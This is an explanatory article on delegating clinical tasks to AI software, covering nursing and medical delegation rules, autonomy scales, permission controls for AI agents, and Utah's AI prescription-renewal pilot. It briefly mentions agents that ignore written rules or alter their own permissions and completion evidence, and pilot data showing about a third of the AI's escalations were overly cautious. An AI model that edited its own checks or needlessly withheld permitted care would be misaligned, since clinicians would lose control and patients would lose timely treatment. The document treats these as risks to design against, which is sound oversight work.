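# Delegating and Overseeing Clinical Work in Teams That Include AI

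## What delegation means in a clinical team and what software changes

Delegation in health care means passing a task to someone else, with the authority to carry it out, while remaining accountable for the decision to delegate. Doctors delegate to nurses and physician associates. Nurses delegate to junior colleagues, support workers and students, and *The nurse's legal duty to safely delegate tasks and to follow up* points out that they also delegate to patients' relatives. Regulators and professional bodies wrote their rules for delegation with people in mind. Hospitals and clinics now also give work to software, which drafts notes and messages, takes histories, estimates which patients are about to get sicker and, in some pilots, renews prescriptions. Some of the existing rules apply quite well to software, while others hardly apply.

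On an ordinary evening on a surgical ward, a nurse asks a healthcare assistant to take the pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen level of a woman who had a bowel operation two days ago. The assistant enters the numbers in the electronic record. A program running in the background combines them with the woman's blood results and displays a warning on the nurse's screen that the patient is at raised risk of deteriorating. The nurse goes to look at her.

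### Delegation, assignment, referral and tools

Whether the nurse has delegated anything depends on the country. In the United States, the main guidance comes from the American Nurses Association (ANA) and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN). Their *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019) reserve the word "delegation" for work beyond a person's usual role, for which that person has had extra training and passed a competence check. Routine work that basic training covers is an assignment, and taking a set of observations would normally count as one. The textbook *Nursing Management and Professional Concepts* gives the example of meals. Helping a patient to eat is routine for an assistant, so a nurse may assign it. If the patient has just had a stroke and may not swallow safely, the nurse must either do it or delegate it to an assistant with additional training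 in feeding.

British usage is wider. The RCN (the Royal College of Nursing, a union and professional body) counts as delegation any transfer of authority to a competent person for a specific task in a specified situation, which includes the observations. American usage is not strict either. The same textbook explains the difference, then gives routine vital signs on a stable patient as something a nurse may delegate. The wider sense is more useful when a team includes software, because a nurse has to ask whether the other person can do the job and see that it gets done properly, whether or not the task was in the job description.

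Referral is different from delegation. *Delegation and referral*, guidance from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, uses "referral" to mean arranging for another professional or service to take over part or all of a patient's care. If the surgeon asks a cardiologist to take over the treatment of the woman's irregular heartbeat, that is a referral. The American guidelines also exclude end-of-shift handoffs between registered nurses from delegation.

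The blood pressure cuff is a tool. The assistant uses it to do the task, and nobody would say that she delegated anything to it. The warning program is harder to classify. No one on the ward asked for its help. The hospital bought it and switched it on for every patient, and it weighed several measurements together, which a nurse would otherwise have had to do.

Authority is the power to carry out a task. *Five Rights of Nursing Delegation*, a reference chapter for nurses, traces it to nurse practice acts (the state laws that govern nursing), employers' policies and job descriptions. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision or its outcome to a patient, employer, regulator or court. Liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm. Accountability and liability can fall on different parties, though the chapter does not separate them. Suppose the assistant misread the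 cuff and the woman came to harm. The nurse might have to explain to a regulator why he gave the job to someone who had never learned it. The hospital might have to pay the damages, because employers accept vicarious liability for their staff, as Wessex LMCs (committees that represent local family doctors) remind their members.

### The American guidelines

The ANA and NCSBN wrote their guidelines for cases that a state's nurse practice act does not cover. The guidelines divide the work of delegating among the employer, the nurse and the person who receives the task.

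The employer must name a nurse leader to oversee delegation. That leader, ideally with a committee, decides which tasks nurses may delegate, to whom and under what circumstances. The employer also trains the people who will take on the tasks, tests their competence, keeps the results on file and retests them periodically. Its written policy may be stricter than state law but cannot be more permissive.

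Nurses decide case by case whether to delegate, based on how stable and predictable the patient is, what training the other person can document, and whether they themselves will be free to supervise. They give instructions specific to the patient, such as no blood draws from the right arm, and stay available. They follow up with both the patient and the colleague, and tell the nurse leader about anyone who seems unfit for a task. A nurse who has doubts about delegating a task should do it personally. Under the guidelines, nurses may not delegate any activity that needs clinical reasoning or critical decision-making.

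A delegatee is by definition someone who receives a task, is competent to do it and has said aloud that they accept it. They must turn down work they have no training for, and should speak up if they do a procedure too rarely to do it safely. They must keep their skill up, report anything unusual and give the task back when the nurse asks for it, and they may not pass it on to anyone else. The delegatee is fully responsible for the task, and the nurse keeps overall accountability for the patient.

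In the mid-1990s, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) reduced the nurse's decision about whether to delegate to a bedside checklist called the five rights of delegation. The task is right if the employer's policy or the job description covers it, and the circumstance is right if the patient is stable. The right person has the skills to do the task. Right directions and communication means the nurse gives specific instructions, the person can ask questions, and they clearly accept the task. Right supervision and evaluation means the nurse monitors the work, steps in if necessary, and checks how the patient fared.

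### The British rules

British doctors and nurses work under different regulators, whose rules on delegation differ on one point. Under GMC guidance in force since January 2024, the person who delegates and the person who accepts share accountability for safe delegation. Delegating doctors answer for the decision to delegate, their instructions and the steps they took to keep the patient safe, and the responsible consultant also answers for the patient's overall management. But doctors who have followed the guidance are not accountable for what the other person then does or fails to do. The GMC has kept to this position in the contested case of delegation to physician associates. Pulse Today, a magazine for family doctors, reported that the regulator's chief executive, Charlie Massey, had assured health service leaders in a letter that the rule covers doctors who delegate to these associates.

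Nurses get no such clear release. The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) Code, as quoted in the NMC's *What went wrong at Gosport?*, requires them to be accountable for their decisions to delegate. They may only delegate tasks within the other person's competence, and must make sure that person is adequately supervised and supported. According to a summary by NIPEC, Northern Ireland's practice and education council for nursing, they must also confirm that the care met the required standard. In its pocket guide, the RCN interprets accountability under the Code as answering for one's own actions, including decisions to delegate, and being able to explain the professional judgment behind them.

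The difference between the two codes is probably small in most cases. A nurse or doctor who chose a competent colleague, gave clear instructions and checked the result has a good defence under either code. But the codes could lead to rather different conclusions about a mistake that a competent colleague made and nobody caught.

The GMC's version of delegation is hard to apply to software. It can release the delegator from part of the accountability presumably because the person who takes on the task has their own duty to the patient. A program has no such duty, so either the clinician remains fully accountable or the rest of the accountability falls to others, such as the managers who installed the program and the company that built it. The GMC's rules on referral may fit this situation better than its rules on delegation. A doctor who refers a patient to an unregulated service must be confident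 that systems exist to verify the safety and quality of its care, and one would want roughly the same assurance about a company running an automated clinic.

In July 2026 the NMC (2026) confirmed that it would consult from September to December on a new draft nursing Code, with stronger wording on professional accountability and on the safe use of technologies such as AI. It had already announced plans for new guidance on delegating, prescribing and using technology. The NMC expects to publish the new Code in autumn 2027.

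### The five rights applied to software

*Empowering Faculty to Incorporate Large Language Models in Nursing*, a paper by nurse educators, proposes using the five rights of delegation to teach students when to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. (The American Organization for Nursing Leadership's *Nurse leaders detail five rights of AI in health care* summarises a separate, similarly named list for managers, which covers objective, approach, competency, data and safeguards.) The educators' idea is a good one for a classroom, but on a ward some of the rights of delegation apply to AI much better than others.

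The right task is easy to write down. A hospital can record what a program may do, under what conditions and with what human review, much as it writes a job description. Such a record is an automation scope of practice. The ban on delegating judgment is harder to apply to software. The textbook's examples of work that a nurse may give only to another registered nurse include admission assessments and the evaluation of care plans, and a program that takes a history or ranks patients by risk is doing something very close to assessment. Read literally, the guidelines would forbid much of what hospitals buy software for. The usual solution is to treat the program's output as information and leave the judgment to the nurse. That is a fair description of the surgical ward, where the nurse got up and looked, but it fits poorly when a program renews a prescription by itself.

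The right circumstance for delegation requires a stable patient, but the whole value of deterioration software lies in finding patients who are becoming unstable. When a warning appears, the nurse comes to the bedside, which arguably serves the purpose of the rule. But if the program wrongly scores a patient as low risk, it prompts no visit. The program has only the data that someone entered, whereas an assistant who came to measure her blood pressure could see that she was grey and confused and would have to report it.

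With the right person, the employer's duties translate well to software: test before use, keep the results, and test again. But the guidelines' periodic checks suit people, who lose a skill gradually through lack of practice, whereas a program can change overnight. The American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a position statement of February 2026, describes systems that adapt over time and update themselves, sometimes through the cloud. It adds that the US Food and Drug Administration has mostly approved "locked" algorithms, which stay the same until the developer updates them. Locking helps, but the program still changes with each update, and even without one it can get worse as patients and practice change. A competence file for software is therefore valid only for one version and for a limited time.

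Staff can give software directions by configuring it or typing an instruction, but the guidelines also call for two-way communication, which ends with the delegatee accepting the task or, if unfit to do it, refusing. The GMC's *Good medical practice* extends this safeguard for British doctors by requiring them to seek help if they doubt their own ability, even after agreeing to do a task alone. Software cannot refuse in this sense. A developer can build in limits, and a chatbot may print a refusal, but those limits hold only in situations that somebody foresaw or that training covered. In other situations, the program will usually produce an output that looks like all its others. The rule against passing a task on is also hard to apply to an AI agent, meaning software built on an AI model that carries out several steps towards a goal. The agent may call on other programs, and the clinician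 who started it may never learn which.

Software is hard to supervise because of the volume of its work, even though a program can log everything it does. A nurse can follow up one assistant's round of observations, but a program may recalculate the risk of every patient in the building each time a new result arrives. The guidelines also expect supervision to have consequences. When a nurse reports poor work, the nurse leader can order more training for the person who did it or take the task away from them. Software has no licence to suspend and can't be disciplined, though the hospital can switch it off or complain to the company. The nurse on the evening shift can often do neither. This problem affects all five rights, because the guidelines leave delegation to the nurse's discretion, but this nurse had no say in delegating work to the software.

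### Tool or delegatee

Nursing bodies mostly describe AI as a tool and say that delegation is the wrong word for using it. Jeanine Santelli, executive director of the ANA's New York branch, opens *Artificial Intelligence and Nursing Practice* (2026) by describing AI as a tool. The College of Registered Nurses of Alberta's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out ten principles and states that AI should enhance clinical judgment without replacing it. The American Academy of Nursing wants every AI policy to require a human in the loop. In April 2026 the ANA convened a think tank whose consensus report keeps nurses as the final accountable decision-makers, according to *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026).

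Accountability requires someone who can give an explanation and suffer a consequence. If managers and clinicians start to call software a delegatee, they may come to feel that it has taken on part of the accountability, even though none has been transferred.

The case against viewing AI as a tool is that some systems now act without a user. Utah has let a company, Doctronic, run a pilot in which its AI legally prescribes routine refills. According to the Academy, it is the first AI to do so. Someone still has to decide what such a system may do, who checks it and how to take the task back, which is what delegation rules are for. The Academy also cites a proposal to license AI much as states license clinicians, with "digital boards" to handle oversight, discipline and liability. A 2025 Oregon law bars non-human entities from using nursing titles, but it does not settle what they may do.

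The two camps disagree more about Utah than about the surgical ward. On the ward, a nurse sees the warning and decides what to do, so either description works. Even there, the tool view makes clear who is accountable but offers little help with how to exercise that accountability. A nurse who has the final decision under the rules still can't see how the program reached its score. The ANA acknowledges the problem in *American Nurses Association Calls for Nurse-Led Guardrails on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), which lists unclear accountability and a lack of nursing-specific standards among the risks. These findings are informed opinion, which the ANA presents as the shared professional judgment of nursing leaders. They don't measure whether patients do better under one description than the other.

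It is most workable to treat software as a delegatee only by analogy. The duties of the employer and the delegating clinician then apply more or less as written, but the delegatee's duties need to be assigned to other people. A named person has to decide in advance when the program must stop and hand over a case, and has to retest it after an update. If no one has that job, the team lacks the safeguards that a human assistant provides by acting responsibly.

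### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a clinician delegates work to software. A family doctor who uses a program to draft replies to patients has chosen it and can stop using it. On the surgical ward, the hospital chose the program for the nurse, so the hospital has more of the duty to test and monitor it.

Clinicians also delegate to colleagues who use software. Suppose the assistant had taken the observations with an app that estimates breathing rate from a video. The nurse would still be delegating to a person, and all five rights would still apply, but being "competent to do the task" would now include knowing when to distrust the app. The nurse might not know that the assistant had used it.

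In the third arrangement, staff act on instructions from software. The nurse went to the bedside because of the program's warning, and a hospital could just as easily use the same program to add a repeat set of observations to the assistant's task list, due in an hour. Under the American guidelines, only a licensed nurse can delegate, so the program has no authority of its own to pass on. Any authority behind the instruction comes from the employer who set it up. The assistant still has the right to say she isn't trained for a task on the list, so she needs a person she can tell.

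## Deciding which tasks software may do

Someone has to decide beforehand which tasks software may do, because it can't reject those it is unfit for. They have to decide task by task, since most clinical workflows mix safe work with dangerous work. A family practice's inbox, for example, holds requests to move an appointment alongside reports of chest pain. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for academic medical centres, software already sorts patients' messages and drafts replies, and in some set-ups it also sends them.

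### Splitting the work and rating each task

The team begins by splitting the workflow into tasks. Suppose a practice divides its inbox into scheduling, explanations of test results, new symptoms and medication changes. Sorting the messages is then a fifth task, with its own risks. For example, a patient might write that she would like to move Thursday's appointment and has felt dizzy since starting her new tablets. If the software files this under scheduling, the message gets the practice's lightest checks. The team should therefore rate the risk of sorting by the most dangerous message the software could misfile. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites a benchmark that recorded task-completion rates of 93% to 100%, but scores of 32% to 88% for the quality of triage (judging how urgent a case is).

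The team then rates each task for severity, urgency, uncertainty, ease of checking and reversibility. Severity is the worst plausible harm if the output is wrong and nobody notices. Urgency determines how long anyone has to catch the mistake. Uncertainty is high when data are missing, or when the software and the clinician disagree. Some outputs are much easier to check than others. A nurse can compare a summary of three potassium results with the laboratory record in seconds, but she can't confirm that a patient's dizziness is harmless without talking to the patient.

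Liu and Liu distinguish reversibility, which is whether someone can undo an action, from recoverability, which is whether the team can still bring the patient's care back on course in time. They describe a hypothetical patient on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and requires regular blood tests, who is travelling when a test falls due. An AI agent moves the test, continues the approved dose, tells him his last result was in range and closes the task. Each step is defensible, and anyone could undo the booking. But if the closed task held the only reminder, nobody will know to do so. For the practice's inbox, this means asking what an appointment is for before letting software move it.

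Next, the team sets a level of autonomy for each task. Risk should limit autonomy, but the two are distinct. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (the dentistry framework) notes that a highly capable system may have little authority if a clinician must approve everything it does in advance. It also warns against treating more autonomy as better design. Finally, the team writes down what the software may do, which data it may see, when it must stop and who then takes over.

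### The A0 to A4 gradient

In November 2026 the same two researchers published *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), which describes five levels of autonomy for clinical software, numbered A0 to A4. For a patient with high blood pressure, software at A0 (informational support) might display her recent readings, and at A1 (advisory decision support) it might suggest a higher dose. At A2 (human-confirmed execution) it would prepare the prescription for a doctor to approve. At A3 (bounded delegated action) it would issue the prescription itself within fixed limits, and at A4 (adaptive autonomous management) it might manage her treatment over months, adapting as readings came in.

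One of the two most important boundaries on this scale is between A1 and A2, where software starts to prepare actions that are ready to carry out. Liu and Liu call this the action-enablement boundary, and beyond it a clinician must give explicit, informed approval for each case before the action goes ahead. Although the change can look trivial on a screen, it means a doctor only has to click to approve a finished order, instead of reading a suggestion and then writing the order.

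The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. From A3 upwards, the software acts without anyone approving the individual case at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of October 2026, draws a similar line between drafting a set of orders and placing them, and recommends human oversight before any irreversible or high-consequence action. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that Utah officials have drafted a bill that would make a similar distinction. Under the bill, an "assistive" system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's decision, while a "directive" system acts before review under an approved protocol. A further class covers systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

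A level applies to one task and one action in a particular workflow, so a single product can have several levels. The level depends on who has the authority to carry out the action and whether a person approves each case. Liu and Liu also record how strongly the software influences decisions, how far into the future its effects reach and whether its scope can adapt, but these features don't determine the level. So a suggestion that doctors accept almost every time remains at A1, even though the software is in practice making the decision.

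Liu and Liu want each deployment to have an automation scope of practice and an "autonomy safety case", which sets out the local evidence for giving the software that much authority and the risks that remain. If the supporting conditions fail, they say, the organisation should withhold, downgrade or suspend the action. They regard greater autonomy as optional, so a task may stay at level A1 or A2.

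### The four-tier scope of practice

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) had proposed a different classification in June. Its version of the automation scope of practice sorts tasks into four tiers. Two of the three researchers also wrote the gradient, so agreement between the two schemes is not independent confirmation.

Tier 0 is work that stays with a physician because the stakes are high, the output is hard to verify, or a mistake would be urgent or irreversible. Examples are a final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing, the choice of treatment and a decision to withhold urgent care. Software may only supply information or options for these tasks. Tier 1 is assistive work that a clinician can easily check and that doesn't lead directly to action, such as drafting a note or summarising past results. Tier 2 is supervised analysis. Software may list possible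 diagnoses or flag a drug interaction, but a clinician must reason independently and then accept, change or reject the output. Tier 3 is work, such as scheduling follow-up visits or helping to prioritise stable outpatient referrals, that software may carry out under fixed rules with an audit trail and later checks.

The numbers are not in order of risk. Tier 0 contains the most dangerous tasks and tier 3 some of the safest, whereas A0 means the software has the least authority. A hospital policy that uses the term "level 0" needs to specify the scheme.

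After giving a task a provisional tier, the institution applies four verification triggers to decide whether the task needs more review:

- the severity of harm if the recommendation is wrong
- how irreversible and time-critical the next action is
- how uncertain the output is, or how sharply it conflicts with the clinician's view
- whether bias in the software could plausibly distort this kind of decision

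Reversible tasks with little uncertainty need only a brief check. More serious triggers require the clinician to reason independently and record that they have done so, and the most serious require a second reviewer or escalation. Because a doctor can hardly detect bias from one patient, Pan and colleagues make the institution mostly responsible for the bias trigger. That trigger could activate automatically when a patient falls outside the population on which the software was validated, or when a local audit finds worse performance for some group. The institution also decides who may act on the output, who must supervise and when a case needs a second opinion.

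A task moves to a stricter tier when the patient is unstable, the data are incomplete or unreliable, the software is working outside its validated use, the recommendation affects a vulnerable or underserved group, or an error would be hard to reverse. For example, a practice may let software reschedule routine visits, but if a man who left hospital yesterday asks to postpone his, a receptionist or nurse should handle the request. The rule depends on someone noticing the change. Software can detect a missing blood result, but if the hospital hasn't sent its discharge letter, the practice's record may still describe the man as stable.

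### The inbox under both schemes

The placements below apply the definitions in each scheme to the practice's four kinds of message. Another practice might reasonably choose stricter ones.

| Task | Main considerations | Tier in Pan and colleagues | Level in Liu and Liu's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a routine visit | Little harm, easy to check and undo, unless the visit is itself a safety check | 3 | A3 if the software books by itself |
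| Explaining a test result | Low risk for a plain summary of a normal result, higher if it needs interpretation | 1 for a summary, 2 for an interpretation | A2 if a reply is ready to send |
| New symptoms | Possibly severe and urgent, hard to judge from a message | 2 for suggesting causes, 0 for deciding that the patient can wait | A1 |
| Medication changes | Possibly severe, dependent on a complete medication list | 2 for flagging a problem, 0 for choosing treatment | A1 for a warning, A2 for a prepared prescription |

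Both schemes let the software book routine visits without case-by-case approval, and with the tasks placed this way, a clinician decides what to do about symptoms and medicines. The gradient puts the prepared prescription at A2 with the letter about a normal cholesterol result, because a clinician approves a finished action in both cases, whereas the tiers separate the prescription from the letter by risk. If the prescription involves choosing a treatment, it belongs in tier 0, and preparing it for signature arguably goes beyond supplying "information or options". The tiers also have no equivalent of A4.

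Using both is probably best. The tiers help a team set an upper limit on what software may do, and the gradient describes what it actually does. If an update adds a "send" button beside text that doctors previously had to copy, the tier stays the same but the level rises from A1 to A2, so the team should look at the task again.

Nobody has tested either scheme prospectively. Pan and colleagues derived theirs from the literature, without formal data collection or an expert consensus process, and have no evidence yet of how it affects workflow or patients. They warn that too many checks could cause delays and alert fatigue. Liu and Liu applied the gradient to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, and they call for independent studies of whether people classify the same software the same way. Both schemes rely on human approval at the middle levels, which is a weaker safeguard than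 it appears because reviewers miss errors in drafted messages.

### Writing down the permissions

Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that industry groups have been writing guidance on AI agents in the absence of federal regulation in the United States. Much therefore depends, for now, on what each organisation puts in its own record.

The record might allow the practice's scheduling agent to offer, book and move routine appointments with named clinicians. It would list the programs the agent may call and block all others. The agent needs to read the message and the calendar, but not the full clinical notes. Without the notes, however, it can't tell that Thursday's visit is a warfarin check. The practice could mark such appointments as fixed, so that the agent sees the restriction but not the diagnosis.

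The stopping conditions should be specific enough for a program to apply. The agent might have to stop if a message mentions a symptom or a medicine, if the appointment is marked as fixed, if information is missing, or if the company has updated the software and nobody has retested it. The record names who takes over, how quickly they must respond and who the backup is. In their paper on recoverability, Liu and Liu don't count acknowledging an alert as a handover. The person taking over must understand what has happened and accept responsibility for what is outstanding. Until someone accepts, the agent's permissions stay restricted, and an urgent case goes straight to the emergency pathway.

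Liu and Liu propose four permission states for an AI agent. In the inbox, "delegated execution" would let the agent book appointments, while "restricted execution" might let it only confirm existing ones. In the "recommendation-only" state, it would suggest times to a receptionist, and under "human control" staff would do the work. A serious problem can move the agent directly to human control. It regains authority only when a person explicitly restores it for a defined scope and period; an improvement in one measurement isn't enough.

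An agent may ignore a written rule, so Liu and Liu propose a separate "execution gate" that checks each consequential action against the agent's current permissions. The agent must not be able to change those permissions, the thresholds that trigger a stop or the evidence that a task is complete. Liu and Liu also propose a ledger that gives every outstanding duty a deadline and an owner. The warfarin test would stay open in the ledger until a clinician had reviewed a result, whatever the agent had done with the appointment. All this takes staff time. If there are more escalations than the nurses can handle, they advise giving the agent less to do or adding supervision, rather than switching off the safety triggers. These controls, too, have yet to be tested clinically.

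### What intensive care staff and data scientists preferred

Clinicians had views on how to divide work with AI before AI agents were common. For *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) observed 30 morning shifts and identified six core tasks in intensive care. They then surveyed 19 data scientists in three rounds, showing them the group's answers after each round, and interviewed 25 physicians and 36 nurses. The data scientists chose among four levels for AI's role. At level 1, AI brings no significant benefit. At level 2, it assists a human who is indispensable. At level 3, it could work alone but is more reliable with human input, and at level 4, it works without human input.

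| Task | Level chosen | Agreement in final round | Data scientists who thought AI should be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 73% | 92% |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 | 90% | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 100% | 92% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 | 90% | 92% |
| Diagnosis | 2 | 90% | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The clinicians broadly agreed, though they gave their views in interviews rather than by voting. They wanted automated monitoring only if it was reliable enough that they didn't have to monitor the AI as well. One resident thought it would be too dangerous for a system to start a treatment directly. The clinicians were more favourable than the data scientists to AI in diagnosis, and all the clinicians accepted it as long as they kept the final decision.

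The percentages are less firm than they look, because the paper reports a single dissenting expert as 9.1%, which suggests that only 11 people answered the questions about levels. If so, the consensus on monitoring was eight out of 11. The study's ethics approvals date from 2019, so some of the opinions may well predate modern chatbots. The data scientists unanimously rejected AI for interacting with patients, which is hard to reconcile with the software that now answers patients' messages, though a bedside conversation in intensive care is very different from a message about an appointment.

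In more recent interviews, reported in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (October 2026), physicians and nurses described a shift from consulting a tool to delegating parts of a workflow. One nurse welcomed the idea of automatic coordination but would still want to know what the system had done.

### Whether accepting risk must stay human

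Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard accept that AI can match or surpass doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but they believe doctors must keep responsibility for what happens next. They made this argument in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, and UVA Research News describes it in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

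Parsons and Rodman start from the difference between diagnosis and management. A diagnosis may have a correct answer, but choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. Trials and guidelines can't fully determine that choice, because many patients have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that differ from those of the people studied. A doctor who departs from the textbook for good reason has to answer for it. They think this ownership is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome". AI has nothing to lose, so in their view it can't take over that role, however accurate it becomes.

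Someone must answer for the outcome, but that person may not need to reason about every case. Doctors already answer for delegating work to a nurse without reviewing each of the nurse's decisions. A senior doctor could similarly answer for a protocol that software follows. The claim about having a stake is plausible, but a stake can also distort judgment, as when a doctor orders an unnecessary test for fear of blame.

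Keeping a person in charge can also harm patients when software would make a better decision than the available clinician, or an equally good one days earlier. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, argue that always requiring a human limits the gains from AI. They would let AI act alone on a defined subset of cases. Liu and Liu write that restricting software "can also cause harm" where patients can't get timely care from a clinician, though they don't think scarcity justifies unrestricted autonomy. Bienefeld and colleagues go further, arguing that full automation may be safer than nominal supervision when a system is nearly perfect but clinicians can't properly control it.

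This reply depends on the software being better, and the evidence that Liu and Liu cite is mixed. In a randomised, blinded study with simulated patients, a research system called AMIE planned care over several visits, and its overall management reasoning was no worse than that of primary care physicians. Parsons and Rodman reserve this kind of reasoning for people. But on PhysicianBench, a test of agents on long tasks in electronic health records, the best system succeeded on only 46% of 100 tasks. The two studies measured different abilities, and neither shows what happens to real patients when software makes the decision.

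The case for keeping a human is therefore stronger for some tasks than for others. An 85-year-old who has fallen twice may have to choose between the risk of a stroke without her blood thinner and the risk of a serious bleed with it. She needs a doctor who will discuss that choice and take responsibility for the advice. When a stable patient runs out of a long-standing blood pressure tablet on a Friday evening, there is usually little to decide, and waiting until Monday carries a risk. Under Utah's pilot, AI handles routine refills like this one. A practice that reserves medication changes for its doctors should therefore record how long patients wait for an answer.

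## Testing the software locally and widening its authority in stages

Writing an automation scope of practice doesn't show that a program can do the tasks in it, especially for a particular hospital's or practice's patients. Evidence from elsewhere often comes from a different task. Doctronic's application to renew prescriptions in Utah, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. But people go to urgent care with a new complaint, while someone who has taken a blood pressure tablet for six years may feel much as usual when she renews it, and the danger is a change she hasn't noticed, such as failing kidneys.

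Testing starts with a statement of intended use, which specifies the patients, the task, the data the software will have, and who will act on its output. The more a test differs from that intended use, the less weight its results deserve.

### Past records, then a silent trial

Before a hospital switches on a deterioration warning like the one on the surgical ward, it can run the program on the records of past patients, whose outcomes it already knows. This is called local validation. Suppose that 2,000 patients had operations last year and 100 of them deteriorated. The program flags 300 patients, including 70 of the 100 who deteriorated. It has missed 30, and 230 of its warnings are false alarms, so nearly one warning in four is right.

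Suppose the hospital also wants the program in its day-surgery unit, where only 10 patients in 2,000 deteriorate. If the program were just as good at telling sick patients from well ones there, it would catch seven of the 10 and raise about 240 false alarms. Only one warning in 35 would be right, and nurses there would soon have good reason to ignore the program. The hospital can't work out this proportion from the supplier's accuracy figures alone, because it also depends on how often the hospital's own patients deteriorate.

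The hospital should also count misses separately for groups in whom the program might do worse, such as very old patients. Often there will be too few cases to tell whether it does. If only four of the 100 patients who deteriorated were over 90, the program could catch all four and still miss many of the next 50 such patients.

Old records are tidier than live ones, so a retrospective test can easily give the program data that it would not have had in time. For example, a blood result that reached the laboratory system at noon may not have reached the program until three. A silent trial deals with this problem by running the program on current patients without showing its output to the staff treating them. The team later compares the output with what happened. The team needs to agree beforehand what to do if someone checking the output sees that a patient is in danger.

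The same method works for prescriptions. The software writes its recommendation to a file the doctor doesn't see, so it can't sway her. She decides on the renewal as usual, and a third person compares her decision with the recommendation. A silent trial can't show how staff will behave once they see the output, which is a reason to release the software in stages afterwards.

### The three phases in Utah

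Utah's pilot is the best-documented example of staged release, and it has no silent trial. The state can waive some of its rules for a company testing AI, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. Utah and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025 and announced the service in January 2026.

A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, which holds records of the prescriptions patients have filled. It then asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, the case goes to a physician. The AI may not start a medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled drug.

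The agreement reduces human review in three phases, much as a supervisor gives a trainee more independence:

- **Phase One:** for the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase Two:** for the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision retrospectively, after the renewal has gone out.
- **Phase Three:** physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

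The agreement counts patients "processed through the system", whatever they take, and has no separate count for each drug class. A commentary in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), interprets it the same way. However, Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians must review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also applies the 250 and the 1,000 to each group of medicines.

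The pilot's list has about 190 medicines in at least nine classes, so requiring 250 checks for each class would mean at least 2,250 decisions checked in advance. The agreement requires only 250 patients in total, or little more than one for each medicine on the list, so Phase One could end before the AI had handled any requests for some of them.

It is also unclear whether the sampling in Phase Three is random. State officials have described it that way, but the agreement provides for a "structured" approach without defining it, so the company might, for example, sample the riskier drugs more heavily. That could be an improvement, but nobody could then treat the error rate in the sample as the overall error rate.

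The agreement's main weakness is that it sets no score that would end a phase or stop the pilot. It only lists what the company must measure, including the share of requests that the AI approves and how often physicians agree. Officials have since written that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase Two, but without a number, someone has to decide what that means after seeing the results. The state has been more exact with a newer pilot, in which the company Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with that system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

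### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician's opinion raised agreement to 97%. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases to a physician. Reviewers considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious, according to the state's data sheet as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026).

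The 97% figure is the share of recommendations that at least one of two physicians agreed with, so a case counted as agreement even when the first physician said no and the second said yes. This is a reasonable way to find recommendations that no doctor would defend, which were about 3% of the total. But it overstates how often an ordinary doctor would have made the same decision, for which 91% is the better estimate.

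Out of 100 typical requests, the AI recommends renewing 72, and the first physician objects to six or seven of those. The AI escalates the other 28, and physicians consider 19 of those escalations right and nine unnecessary. The first physicians therefore want to hold back about 26 requests, and the AI holds back 19 of them, or roughly three quarters. That figure matters more for safety than the 91%, but nobody publicised it.

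If the physicians would have renewed the nine needlessly escalated requests, they would have renewed about three quarters of all requests, so a program that approved every request without asking a question would have matched them about 75% of the time. The AI's 91% is clearly better, but less impressive when compared with that baseline than with zero.

On October 22, 2026, the radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published figures for a longer period, taken from Doctronic's reports to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of these figures, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 72%, because the two percentages probably have different denominators. A request can fail before the AI recommends anything, for instance if the photograph is unreadable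 or the patient gives up. But the lower figure is a better guide to how likely the service is to renew a patient's prescription.

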